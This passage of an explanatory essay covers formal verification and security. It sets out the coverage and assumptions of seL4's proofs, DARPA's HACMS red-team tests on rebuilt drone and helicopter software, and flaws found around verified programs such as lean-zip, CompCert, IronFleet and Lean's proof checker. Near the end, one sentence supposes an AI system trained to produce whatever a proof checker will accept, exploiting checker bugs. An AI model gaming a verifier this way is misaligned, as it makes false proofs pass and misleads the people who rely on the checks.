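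Proving these properties catches only the errors that violate them. In the comments under LWN's *Firefox* (2026), one reader observed that code can pass verification against a wrong specification, while a language model may flag a rule that nobody could have intended. AI search could therefore be useful even on proved code, by looking for rules that are precise but mistaken.

The last link connects the C code to the binary, the machine code that runs. A compiler might drop the check on *i* because it interprets an ambiguous part of C differently from the proof. For some processors, separate tools prove that the binary behaves as the C code does in the proof. Compilers do make such mistakes. In 2026, seL4's developers had to fix a case in which version 14.2 of the GCC compiler mistranslated one of seL4's system calls on RISC-V, an open processor design.

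With all the links in place, the binary can do only what the C code does, the C code can do only what the specification allows, and the specification never allows an unauthorised write. But the designer can still hand out the wrong capabilities. If the web server in the example gets one for the key's memory, the attacker can read the key even though every proof holds. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that in some configurations a proved start-up program hands out capabilities exactly as the designer's written plan specifies, but the plan itself still has to be correct.

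No single proof covers every version of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and later news from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work. Each row describes the best-covered configuration. The "fast path" is an optimised route through the kernel for common messages.

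| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | No | No |

The gaps in seL4's proofs are largest on x86, the processor design used in most PCs and many servers. Even the 32-bit Arm configuration with the full set of proofs has no floating-point support and cannot run other operating systems in virtual machines. A buyer still needs to check which proofs cover the configuration they plan to use.

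### What the proofs cost

The first proof of the C code took 11 person-years, not counting work on tools that later projects could reuse. It came to 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs grew to well over a million lines as the developers extended them to more processors, features and security properties.

Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes four times the work. If lines of code stand in for specification length, Linux is about 4,700 times as large as the kernel that the first proof covered, and a proof of Linux would take roughly 240 million person-years. Dividing a system with a specification of size n into k independent modules of equal size cuts the effort from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k. If Linux could be divided into 4,700 such modules, the total would fall to about 52,000 person-years.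 Even that estimate is optimistic, because real modules depend on one another and describing their connections makes the specifications longer.

Proofs of new seL4 features can lag years behind their design. Researchers published the design of seL4's mixed-criticality version in 2018. This version lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor by limiting each one's time. For example, a network driver might get 2 microseconds in every 10. Proofcraft finished the proof of functional correctness for this version in June 2026, on RISC-V only, and is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

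Heiser argues that the original effort was no greater than that of conventional engineering for high-assurance software, which produces no proof, but he accepts that only something as reusable as a kernel can justify it. People wrote most of these proofs by hand. AI now writes proofs for some existing libraries, and it may change how much effort proofs take.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the kernel that its developers have checked by other means or have to take on trust. The proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code, which run before its starting point, and some 340 lines of assembly code for each processor design. Together these make up roughly one in seven lines of the kernel. The developers review this code by hand. They once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification, so the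 gap is due more to the effort required than to any limit on what can be proved.

The proofs also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that devices do not bypass the kernel to write to memory. Network cards and disk controllers can do this through direct memory access (DMA). A hardware unit called an IOMMU can confine a device to its own part of memory, and Heiser relies on it to contain borrowed Linux drivers. But none of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU, so this protection depends on unproved code and on the hardware.

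Rowhammer breaks a more basic assumption of the proofs, that memory keeps what the kernel wrote there. In some memory chips, accessing one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in the rows next to it. If a flipped bit changed the rights in a capability, a program could gain a right that nobody had granted, even though every kernel instruction was correct.

Spectre and Meltdown exploit the way modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. When the processor guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work may leave traces in the cache that another program can detect by timing its own memory reads. The hardware model behind the confidentiality proof includes neither timing nor discarded instructions, so the theorem remains true of the model even though a real machine can leak secrets this way. The developers added countermeasures on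 x86 in version 9.0.0, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists them as unverified.

Researchers at UNSW Sydney, where seL4's creators work, are trying to close the timing gap with a method called time protection. Programs that must not leak to each other get separate parts of the shared caches. When the processor switches between them, the kernel clears whatever it cannot divide and waits until a fixed time has passed. According to Rob Sison's entry in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), a change of approach has removed the main reason this work kept breaking the existing proofs. The team has also built one-way message channels on a RISC-V processor that are meant to leak nothing in the other direction. The proof of time protection for the C code is unfinished, and the channels have no proof yet.

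Even setting aside leaks through timing, confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel runs on a preset timetable, not between every pair of threads. Until June 2026, developers had to fix a single timetable when they built the kernel. They can now load several, for example one for start-up and another for normal operation.

All the proofs are for a single processor core. When the kernel runs on several cores, two of its operations can overlap, and a proof would have to cover every way they might interleave. Two organizations are working on multicore designs, but neither has a finished proof. Proofcraft is extending the existing proofs to a design with a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which avoids most of this problem. Riverside Research, an American non-profit, has a prototype in which one core runs the kernel on behalf of all the others.

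### Flaws that seL4's developers have fixed

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) together describe seven security flaws, which show where problems have arisen.

| Release | Flaw | Place | In verified configurations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Crash | Multicore virtual machines on Arm | No |
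| July 2024 | Crash | Cache handling on 64-bit Arm | No |
| July 2024 | Old memory contents still visible | Cache handling on Arm | Possibly |
| November 2025 | Crash | Virtual machines on x86 | No |
| July 2026 | Crash | Cache handling on 32-bit Arm | Yes |
| July 2026 | Attacker's code runs in the kernel | Virtual machines on x86 | No |
| July 2026 | A register's value overwritten or leaked | Virtual machines on Arm | Yes |

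None of the seven flaws was in C code covered by a proof. At least two were still present in verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache handling and register saving work correctly, and they did not. The proofs were still valid, but the system could crash. The flaw in 32-bit Arm affected every earlier version, so it had been public since the developers released the source code in July 2014. The danger was limited because systems with a fixed layout do not normally give their components the capabilities needed to cause the crash.

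The x86 flaw that let an attacker run code in the kernel fits the reset claim. It affected the support for 64-bit virtual machines added in July 2024 and remained for two years. The people who added this code had long experience with one of the most carefully built kernels in the world, but they still shipped a critical flaw in code the proof didn't cover. Proving the mixed-criticality version uncovered several more bugs in code that had already been released. In the *a*/*r* model, seL4's unproved parts gain new flaws at a rate *a* well above zero.

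A clean record for the proved code is weak evidence on its own because the code is so small. OpenBSD's original code had 8.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines over seven and a half years. At that rate, 10,000 lines would have had an average of 0.09 reports, so the most likely number is zero even without a proof. At the rate for OpenBSD's worst group of newer code, 33 per million lines, the average would still have been only 0.33.

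The contrast between seL4's proved and unproved parts is better evidence, since the same project produced both. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the proof either, because developers who trust the proof tend to look for flaws elsewhere, and virtual machines and cache handling are hard to get right in any kernel.

seL4 17.0.0, released after August 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the scope of the proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers thanked Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues". They did not give a count or mention a model or method. Given Anthropic's other work in 2026, it probably found the issues with AI search, which would mean that AI search found flaws in parts of seL4 that the proofs don't cover.

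No one has published an account of an AI model searching seL4's proved code for flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has tried hard and failed. A lack of reported flaws would be stronger evidence of security for Linux, which has far more users and far more people looking for flaws. Researchers could help by publishing a search of the proved C code and its specification, including how much effort they spent and which attempts failed.

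### Devices that never get updates

Schaumann's complaint about 432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days led to an argument on oss-security, an open-source security mailing list, about formally proved kernels. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Wheeler (2026) wrote that any connected device that cannot take updates will soon be vulnerable, whichever ordinary kernel it runs, so manufacturers should plan for updates. If a kernel must never change, Wheeler wrote, manufacturers need a formally proved one such as seL4 and will have to give up a lot of functionality. Most people have preferred to keep the functionality and install the updates.

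The July 2026 fixes complicate this advice. A manufacturer who had shipped a verified 32-bit Arm configuration, expecting never to update it, would also have shipped the cache flaw. A proof removes the need for updates only in the code it covers, and only on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes.

Peter Gutmann (2026), of the University of Auckland, called the proved kernel "the textbook answer" and offered simpler software as a practical one. A ceiling fan controller, for example, doesn't need Linux. It can run on a minimal real-time operating system, or run a simple loop that waits for events, with no operating system at all. Such a device needs no proof if it is "basic enough that there's nothing there to attack". Gutmann thought leaving out the shell, the program that runs typed commands, would probably improve device security more than any other single change.

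Keeping the code small is surely enough for a ceiling fan, and it costs much less than a proof. Heiser's rule of thumb for ordinary software is one to three bugs per thousand lines, so a 2,000-line controller would have two to six bugs, and perhaps none that an attacker could use. But small size helps less once a device has to run programs that must be protected from each other, because a single flaw in the code that separates them can expose everything. Heiser points out that QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems with small kernels, have all had critical vulnerabilities.

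John Haxby (2026), formerly of Oracle, doubted that the kernel was the right place to look. Most of the breaches Haxby had seen were in application code that people had not updated because updating was too difficult. In home routers, the weak point was usually a badly written web application and very rarely the kernel. One customer wanted to remove the shell from a system that also contained Python, which would have served an attacker just as well. Haxby wanted manufacturers to build in automatic updates from the start, and expected bugs "somewhere in the application stack" however good the kernel's proof was.

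Haxby is right about where attackers usually get in, and seL4 is designed to limit what they can reach afterwards, as with the web server that could request signatures but not read the key. This protects valuable data only if the designer has kept it away from the vulnerable application. If the application needs the data to do its job, an attacker who takes over the application gets the data too.

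Alan Coopersmith (2026), an engineer on Oracle's Solaris operating system, said that proofs had not protected anyone from Spectre and Meltdown, because processors behaved differently from people's models of them. A proof of an operating system is also unlikely to cover the firmware inside a computer's devices. The seL4 Foundation concedes both points in its list of assumptions.

Some of these gaps are getting smaller. Engineers at the verification company Galois built a model of a network device from its datasheet, then proved an existing seL4 driver for the device correct against that model. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy's group instead derives its device models from the hardware's design files, which it can do because its chip is open source. Owners of ordinary commercial chips rarely have those files.

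### Who uses seL4

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began studying seL4 in 2016 to see how the proofs fitted its process for approving secure systems. It later invested in seL4, helped pay for the proofs on 64-bit Arm, and has spent several years on projects that build products and systems with the kernel. It also reported two possible problems in unproved Arm code, which the developers dealt with in the July 2024 release. Ten years of support from an agency that knows how states attack computers is a good sign, although the NCSC is no longer a neutral judge because it now backs seL4.

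The Chinese carmaker NIO uses seL4 in mass-produced electric cars, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. MEP has built it into a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and national security bodies also use it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested it in aircraft. ABB, which makes control systems for power and transport, has been evaluating it for running critical and less critical functions on the same hardware. The market for seL4 is still small, while QNX, which has no comparable proof, is in more than 275 million cars.

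The biggest obstacle to building on seL4 is that builders have to supply their own file system, network code and drivers, which is why Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful projects so far have either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates from their university. LionsOS, a newer system from UNSW Sydney, provides the missing parts as small, separate modules. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser expects LionsOS to be fully verified in 2027. Builders can also run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, but it brings Linux's flaws with it, and only the virtual machine's isolation protects the rest of the system.

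European law may give manufacturers a commercial reason to make the effort. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. June Andronick, Proofcraft's chief executive, found that the draft standard for operating systems under the Act did not mention formal verification. The maker of a proved kernel would still have had to provide weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted Andronick's three additions, which cover functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, though the standard is not yet final.

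## DARPA's helicopter and drone tests of rebuilt flight software

The proofs about seL4 cover only the kernel, so they leave open whether a whole vehicle built on it could resist skilled attackers. DARPA tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran in three phases of 18 months and ended in 2017. It hired a "red team" of professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, to attack the vehicles before and after their software was rebuilt. The programme's managers describe the work in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), and seL4's developers describe it in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018).

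The programme also covered ground vehicles, but the best-documented results come from an $18 million project on two aircraft. One was a hobby quadcopter with open-source software. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Researchers tried each method on the quadcopter before Boeing's engineers applied it to the helicopter.

The red team had six weeks, all the documentation and the complete source code. At first it could attack only from a distance, because remote attacks can hit many vehicles at once. DARPA assumed that the hardware worked correctly and ruled out radio jamming.

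Attackers easily broke into both original aircraft. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and took control. DARPA's undated case study, *HACMS*, says Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to attack. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. The attackers could then have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

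### The rebuilt aircraft under attack

In the first phase, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines by DARPA's count. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a new language that generates memory-safe C code. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic and allows only fixed-length arrays, which rules out many common errors. The researchers proved that the software was memory-safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message would eventually reach the motor controller. The new version could do only about 80% of the original's GPS navigation between waypoints. The red team had not broken in after six weeks.

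These proofs established much less than seL4's do, since they leave room for logic flaws in the flight software.

In the second phase, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and deliberately added unproved software, Linux and a camera application, to its mission computer, which handles communication and planning. They used seL4 to separate this software from the critical code. Boeing had already put seL4 underneath the helicopter's old software in the first phase, and now separated that software's parts in a similar way. This time the red team also received administrator rights inside the Linux part, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks, it had found no way out of that part and no way to disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft flew on normally.

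The third phase added a geofence, protected code that keeps the aircraft inside a set area whatever the other software does. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while malicious software attacked it from a USB device and the camera system. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter completed its course safely. The flight showed how much the builders trusted their work, but it is weaker evidence than the six-week tests because it covered only particular attacks.

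### Replacing the helicopter's software step by step

Boeing started from the helicopter's existing mission-computer software, which was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. Klein and colleagues use a simplified version of it to explain how engineers can replace such a system gradually.

The engineers first put all the old software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. A virtual machine imitates a computer, so an operating system can run inside it much as before. This step made nothing safer, because an intruder could still reach everything inside the virtual machine. The engineers then divided the software between two virtual machines, one for communicating with the ground and one for navigating by camera, and put the network connection in a separate component. seL4 allowed these parts to communicate only through a few narrow channels. Finally, the engineers took the ground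 link, encryption and mission planning out of Linux and rewrote them in Ivory, but left the camera and Wi-Fi software in Linux.

The table shows how much of the helicopter's software remained unproved at the end.

| Part | Original | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | Linux | seL4 |
| Ground link, encryption and mission planning | C++ on Linux | Ivory, running directly on seL4 |
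| Camera software | On Linux | In a Linux virtual machine |
| Flight computer's operating system | A simple timed loop | VxWorks, a commercial system without a proof like seL4's |
| Flight control | C | Ivory for the outer control loops and for input and output |

An attacker who controls the camera software and all of Linux still cannot steer the helicopter. Commands reach the flight computer only through the encryption component, which rejects any without valid credentials. The attacker cannot read the keys, because the Linux virtual machine has no capability for the memory that holds them. The attacker can send false camera data, but the mission planner checks that data before using it. Taking over the network component, which is ordinary C code, would not help much, since the attacker could only alter encrypted packets, which would then fail the check. Boeing accepted an unproved system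 on the flight computer because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

The rule that only authorised commands reach the flight computer therefore depends on seL4, the encryption component and the connections between the parts, not on Linux. In the *a*/*r* model, Linux gains new flaws as fast as before, but most of them no longer help an attacker steer the helicopter.

The connections are easy to get wrong because a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The developers had a tool that generates the connections from a short description of the parts, along with proofs that they match the description. The argument that this description made the whole aircraft secure was still informal. Klein and colleagues also warn that the method is less useful if the layout changes while the system runs, or if security depends on many trusted components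 or very large ones.

### What six weeks of attack can show

The results count against the reset claim. By Heiser's rule of thumb, the quadcopter's 80,000 new lines would contain 80 to 240 bugs. Yet the red team could not break into the replacement, even though it had easily taken over the original with the same access and time.

The tests show less clearly which change stopped the attacks. The original quadcopter did not encrypt its commands, so encryption alone would have stopped some of the first attacks. The second phase tested the isolation more directly, because the attackers started inside the aircraft's system and had to get past the isolation.

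Even in the second phase, the helicopter may not have run a version of seL4 with a finished proof. The original mission computer had an x86 processor, and in 2018 Klein and colleagues listed current proofs only for 32-bit Arm. Boeing reused the old Linux system, so it probably kept the x86 processor too. If it did, the helicopter's success is evidence for a small kernel and careful separation, but only indirectly for formal verification.

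Six weeks is also a short time. Suppose the red team worked 40 hours a week and was equally likely to succeed in any hour. If a break-in took T hours on average, the chance of failing for all 240 hours would be

e^(−240/T)

For T = 80, this is 5%. One failed test is therefore fairly good evidence that the team would have needed more than 80 hours on average, compared with less than one hour for the original helicopter. Two failed tests raise the figure to 160 hours, or four working weeks. That is a large improvement, but a capable state can spend far longer on a target it values. AI agents can also search in parallel at low cost, as Anthropic's work on OpenBSD showed.

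In the formally verified code, the red team mainly checked the assumptions behind the proofs. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the team recorded no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components, and called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack". Everyone who published these results had helped to run the programme or build the software. They describe the red team as "friendly adversaries" who pointed out problems for the next round of work, but do not list those problems.

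The programme also did not cover harmful commands from an authorised user. Cofer and colleagues assumed that such a user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, and saw no simple defence if an attacker took over the user's identity. Someone who controls the ground station can send commands that are valid but dangerous at that moment, and the HACMS checks would let them through. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) address this gap by adding a monitor that tests each command against safety rules, and use seL4 to stop other software on the drone from bypassing it. So far they have shown this in simulation. The HACMS geofence should also limit some of the damage, though it would not prevent a crash inside the permitted area.

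### The DEF CON challenge

On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Attackers could do anything inside the camera's virtual machine, including crash it, but could not reach the flight controls from there. The operators could restart the virtual machine from the ground. DARPA had disabled the drone's ability to fly, partly to comply with safety rules.

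Gernot Heiser overstated the result when he announced in 2021 that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". A single break-in would have shown a problem with the design, but a failure to break in means little without knowing how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent. Reports of the event do not give those details. Anyone who already had a working attack on seL4 might also have preferred to keep it secret.

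These attackers probably missed a flaw in the kernel, although its source code had been public for seven years by the time of the contest. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor, so its kernel almost certainly contained the cache-handling flaw that seL4's developers fixed in July 2026. The flaw may have been unreachable from the camera's virtual machine, as it is in most systems with a fixed layout. Either way, the contest could not have shown that the kernel was free of flaws.

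DARPA says the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Amorim and colleagues note that the quadcopter's autopilot software was never widely used. Few people have therefore had much reason to try hacking it.

### Trials since HACMS

Later projects have mostly applied the building method to other systems. DARPA says it has used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In 2026 the engineering company DornerWorks was preparing to move satellite software onto seL4 in the same gradual way, according to the seL4 Foundation's conference abstracts. All of the old flight software would start in a virtual machine, and developers would then move applications out one at a time. The satellite would have a complete working system at every step, so its owners could launch before the work was finished and leave less critical programs in the virtual machine permanently.

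HACMS depended on specialists, and Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. DARPA's follow-up programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers use formal-methods tools. It lasts 42 months and includes a red team and a separate group to measure the results, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*. One of its teams, led by Collins Aerospace (2025), has run unmodified multi-drone coordination software in a virtual machine on seL4, using real hardware connected to a simulated mission. This corresponds to the first step of the helicopter's conversion, which does not make the system safer by itself.

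The Collins team is also using AI to build systems. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI coding model to turn written requirements for an infant incubator's temperature controller into formal specifications. The model worked for 33 minutes without finishing one block. With reusable rules drawn from a worked example and a checker that sent errors back for repair, the system completed every task in the trial, including more than 40 specifications. The second attempt also seems to have used a newer model, which may explain some of the improvement. The incubator is a standard teaching example and far simpler than an aircraft.

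DARPA is trying to apply these methods to weapons already in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* names the MQ-9 Reaper drone as the US Air Force's first pilot system. Testing a typical software upgrade on an old weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and DARPA hopes proofs will shorten the testing.

Neither effort appears to have published red-team results, and there is no public record of an AI agent attacking the HACMS aircraft or a successor. The strongest evidence from whole vehicles therefore comes from tests in which human attackers had weeks to work. Those tests took place years before models could search code as they do now. The quadcopter's software is open source, so researchers outside DARPA could repeat the second-phase test with AI agents. The agents could start with control of the Linux part and have months instead of weeks to break out of it.

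## Verified programs that failed in their unverified parts

The aircraft's verified components held up against DARPA's red team, but other verified programs have turned out to have flaws. In each case, it matters whether the proof was wrong or the flaw was in something the proof did not cover.

### A compression library proved correct in Lean

The C library zlib compresses and unpacks data in the Linux kernel and in a great many devices. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who helps develop Lean, built a new version called lean-zip in about 660 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Lean is a programming language and a tool for writing and checking proofs. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), described the result in *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

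One of the main theorems is that, for any data x smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(x)) = x

This guarantees that lean-zip never loses data it has compressed itself. But an attacker would send a file that no compressor produced, and this theorem doesn't cover such files. The theorem would hold even for two functions that returned their input unchanged, so lean-zip also needs its tests and its other proofs, which are about the compression format.

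In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip and published the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library and wrote 48 test files modelled on past zlib vulnerabilities. It found no memory errors in the Lean code in 105,823,818 test runs.

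It did find two flaws elsewhere. The code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered, did not check a size stated in the file, so a malformed archive could crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check, so the rebuild had lost one of the old lessons that Spolsky and Nyffenegger worry about losing.

The more serious flaw was a buffer overflow, a kind of out-of-bounds write. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, and affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Lean's developers fixed it on 14 April and added checks to similar calculations, so that a future mistake of this kind would stop the program instead of corrupting memory (Lean, 2026).

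If the test inputs had been random draws, a hundred million clean runs would put the rate of memory errors below about one in 35 million, with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose inputs at random, and they need only one that causes an error. The test is also weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it looks, because fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. A Rust version without proofs might have done just as well.

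### Unproved code next to the proof

An older experiment better isolates the effect of a proof because it tested verified and unverified programs with the same tool. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from some valid program.

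One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, an early stage the proof did not cover. It found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange and optimise code, although it found bugs in those stages of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of these reports. By early 2011, tests using about six years of processor time had found no wrong-code bugs in the newest development version, while each of the commercial compilers had failed within a few hours.

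CompCert had an advantage in this comparison because it leaves out some aggressive optimisations that other compilers attempt. Csmith also didn't generate programs with strings or floating-point numbers at the time. Even so, a whole kind of flaw had disappeared from new code and did not reappear under heavy testing, which counts against the reset claim.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They reported 16 bugs, 11 of them in what they call the shim layer, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Nine of those 11 could crash or hang a server, and one in Verdi let a client slip extra commands into a request. They also looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols,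 the rules that keep the servers' copies consistent, but found none in more than eight months.

For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including the widely used ZooKeeper and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems have far more features and users.

The 12 protocol bugs made up about 2% of the 555 bugs in the same sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 390, or 70%. In the *a*/*r* model, a perfect proof of the protocol alone would therefore lower *a*, the rate at which developers add flaws, by only about 2%.

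### Specifications with something missing

A network can deliver the same request twice. IronFleet's code ensured that its servers carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. They added a comment to make this clear. Until then, a programmer could have accidentally removed the protection without warning.

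A gap of this kind left nearly every Wi-Fi device open to attack. WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, starts each connection with a handshake in which the device and the network agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both sides' identities. KRACK, an attack published in 2017, made a device install the same key again, which reset counters that must never repeat while a key is in use. An attacker within radio range could then decrypt some of the traffic.

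The theorems were still true after KRACK, because the attack did not reveal the key or let the attacker impersonate either side in the handshake. Their model left out the installation of the key. The flaw was in the standard, so even a correct implementation was likely to have it, and it went unnoticed for more than a decade. One of the discoverers found it by rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code and wondering what would happen if a certain function ran twice.

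In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. The researchers had the advantage of knowing what the earlier model had missed. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages. In the patched standard, they found no attack on the keys shared between a device and its network.

Incomplete or mistaken specifications are not rare. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library.

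### Wrong assumptions about the environment

Every proof about a program relies on assumptions about its surroundings. For example, seL4's proofs make assumptions about caches and memory. Chapar's developers assumed a network that neither loses nor repeats messages, but its servers communicated over UDP, an internet protocol that allows both. One repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, breaking the consistency the proof was meant to guarantee. The developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions do, and suggested several ways to make the network code meet them.

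Verdi's proof didn't cover the program's memory use. If one server fell far behind the others, a function generated from proved code could run out of memory and crash the server helping the slow one catch up. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim-layer bugs, but the crash happened while proved code was running.

CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of one number in an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce instructions that do not exist. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected them, so nobody received a faulty program.

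### Tools that accept false proofs

When IronFleet's theorem prover crashed, its build tool misread the output and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made it crash, so a developer could have run a check that passed every program. The developers fixed both problems. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs.

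AI search has since found flaws in that part of Lean. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw in the small core program that checks every proof. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because of a second flaw in the core. Gopinathan reduced it to a short example, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

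The security company Trail of Bits found another flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A faulty function for cutting up text, outside Lean's core, let Lean approve a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

Running a second, independently written checker helps but isn't a complete defence. The checker nanoda did not share the flaw behind the Collatz result, but according to Lean, Kumar built a proof that also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. An honest developer is unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but the danger is greater when the proof comes from a stranger or from an AI system trained to produce whatever the checker will accept.

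### The dispute over libcrux

A dispute over libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library, involved several of these problems. Its maker, Cryspen, had advertised "the highest level of assurance". On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* contested that claim and reported flaws in libcrux and related libraries. One flaw could let a counter wrap around to zero, making the program reuse numbers that must be different for every message.

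In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Bhargavan compared libcrux with HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. The HACL* developers generate 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source, and the library also needs 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unverified C. Bhargavan argued that verification lets reviewers concentrate on much less code.

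Symbolic Software responded the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which described three errors in modules that Cryspen's documentation listed as verified. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a key-agreement standard designed to resist quantum computers, and the third was a false statement in a proof. The running code was correct in all three places, so it disagreed with the specification or the proof, and a full check should have failed. But the default settings made the tools accept these modules without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that changed the settings. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen verifies all the code again before accepting any change, which can be true only if "all" excludes the skipped modules.

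Symbolic Software (2026) later reported two more flaws in the library, both places where the running code for digital signatures violated the published standard. Cryspen fixed both in March and credited the discoverer. By June, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) listed 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

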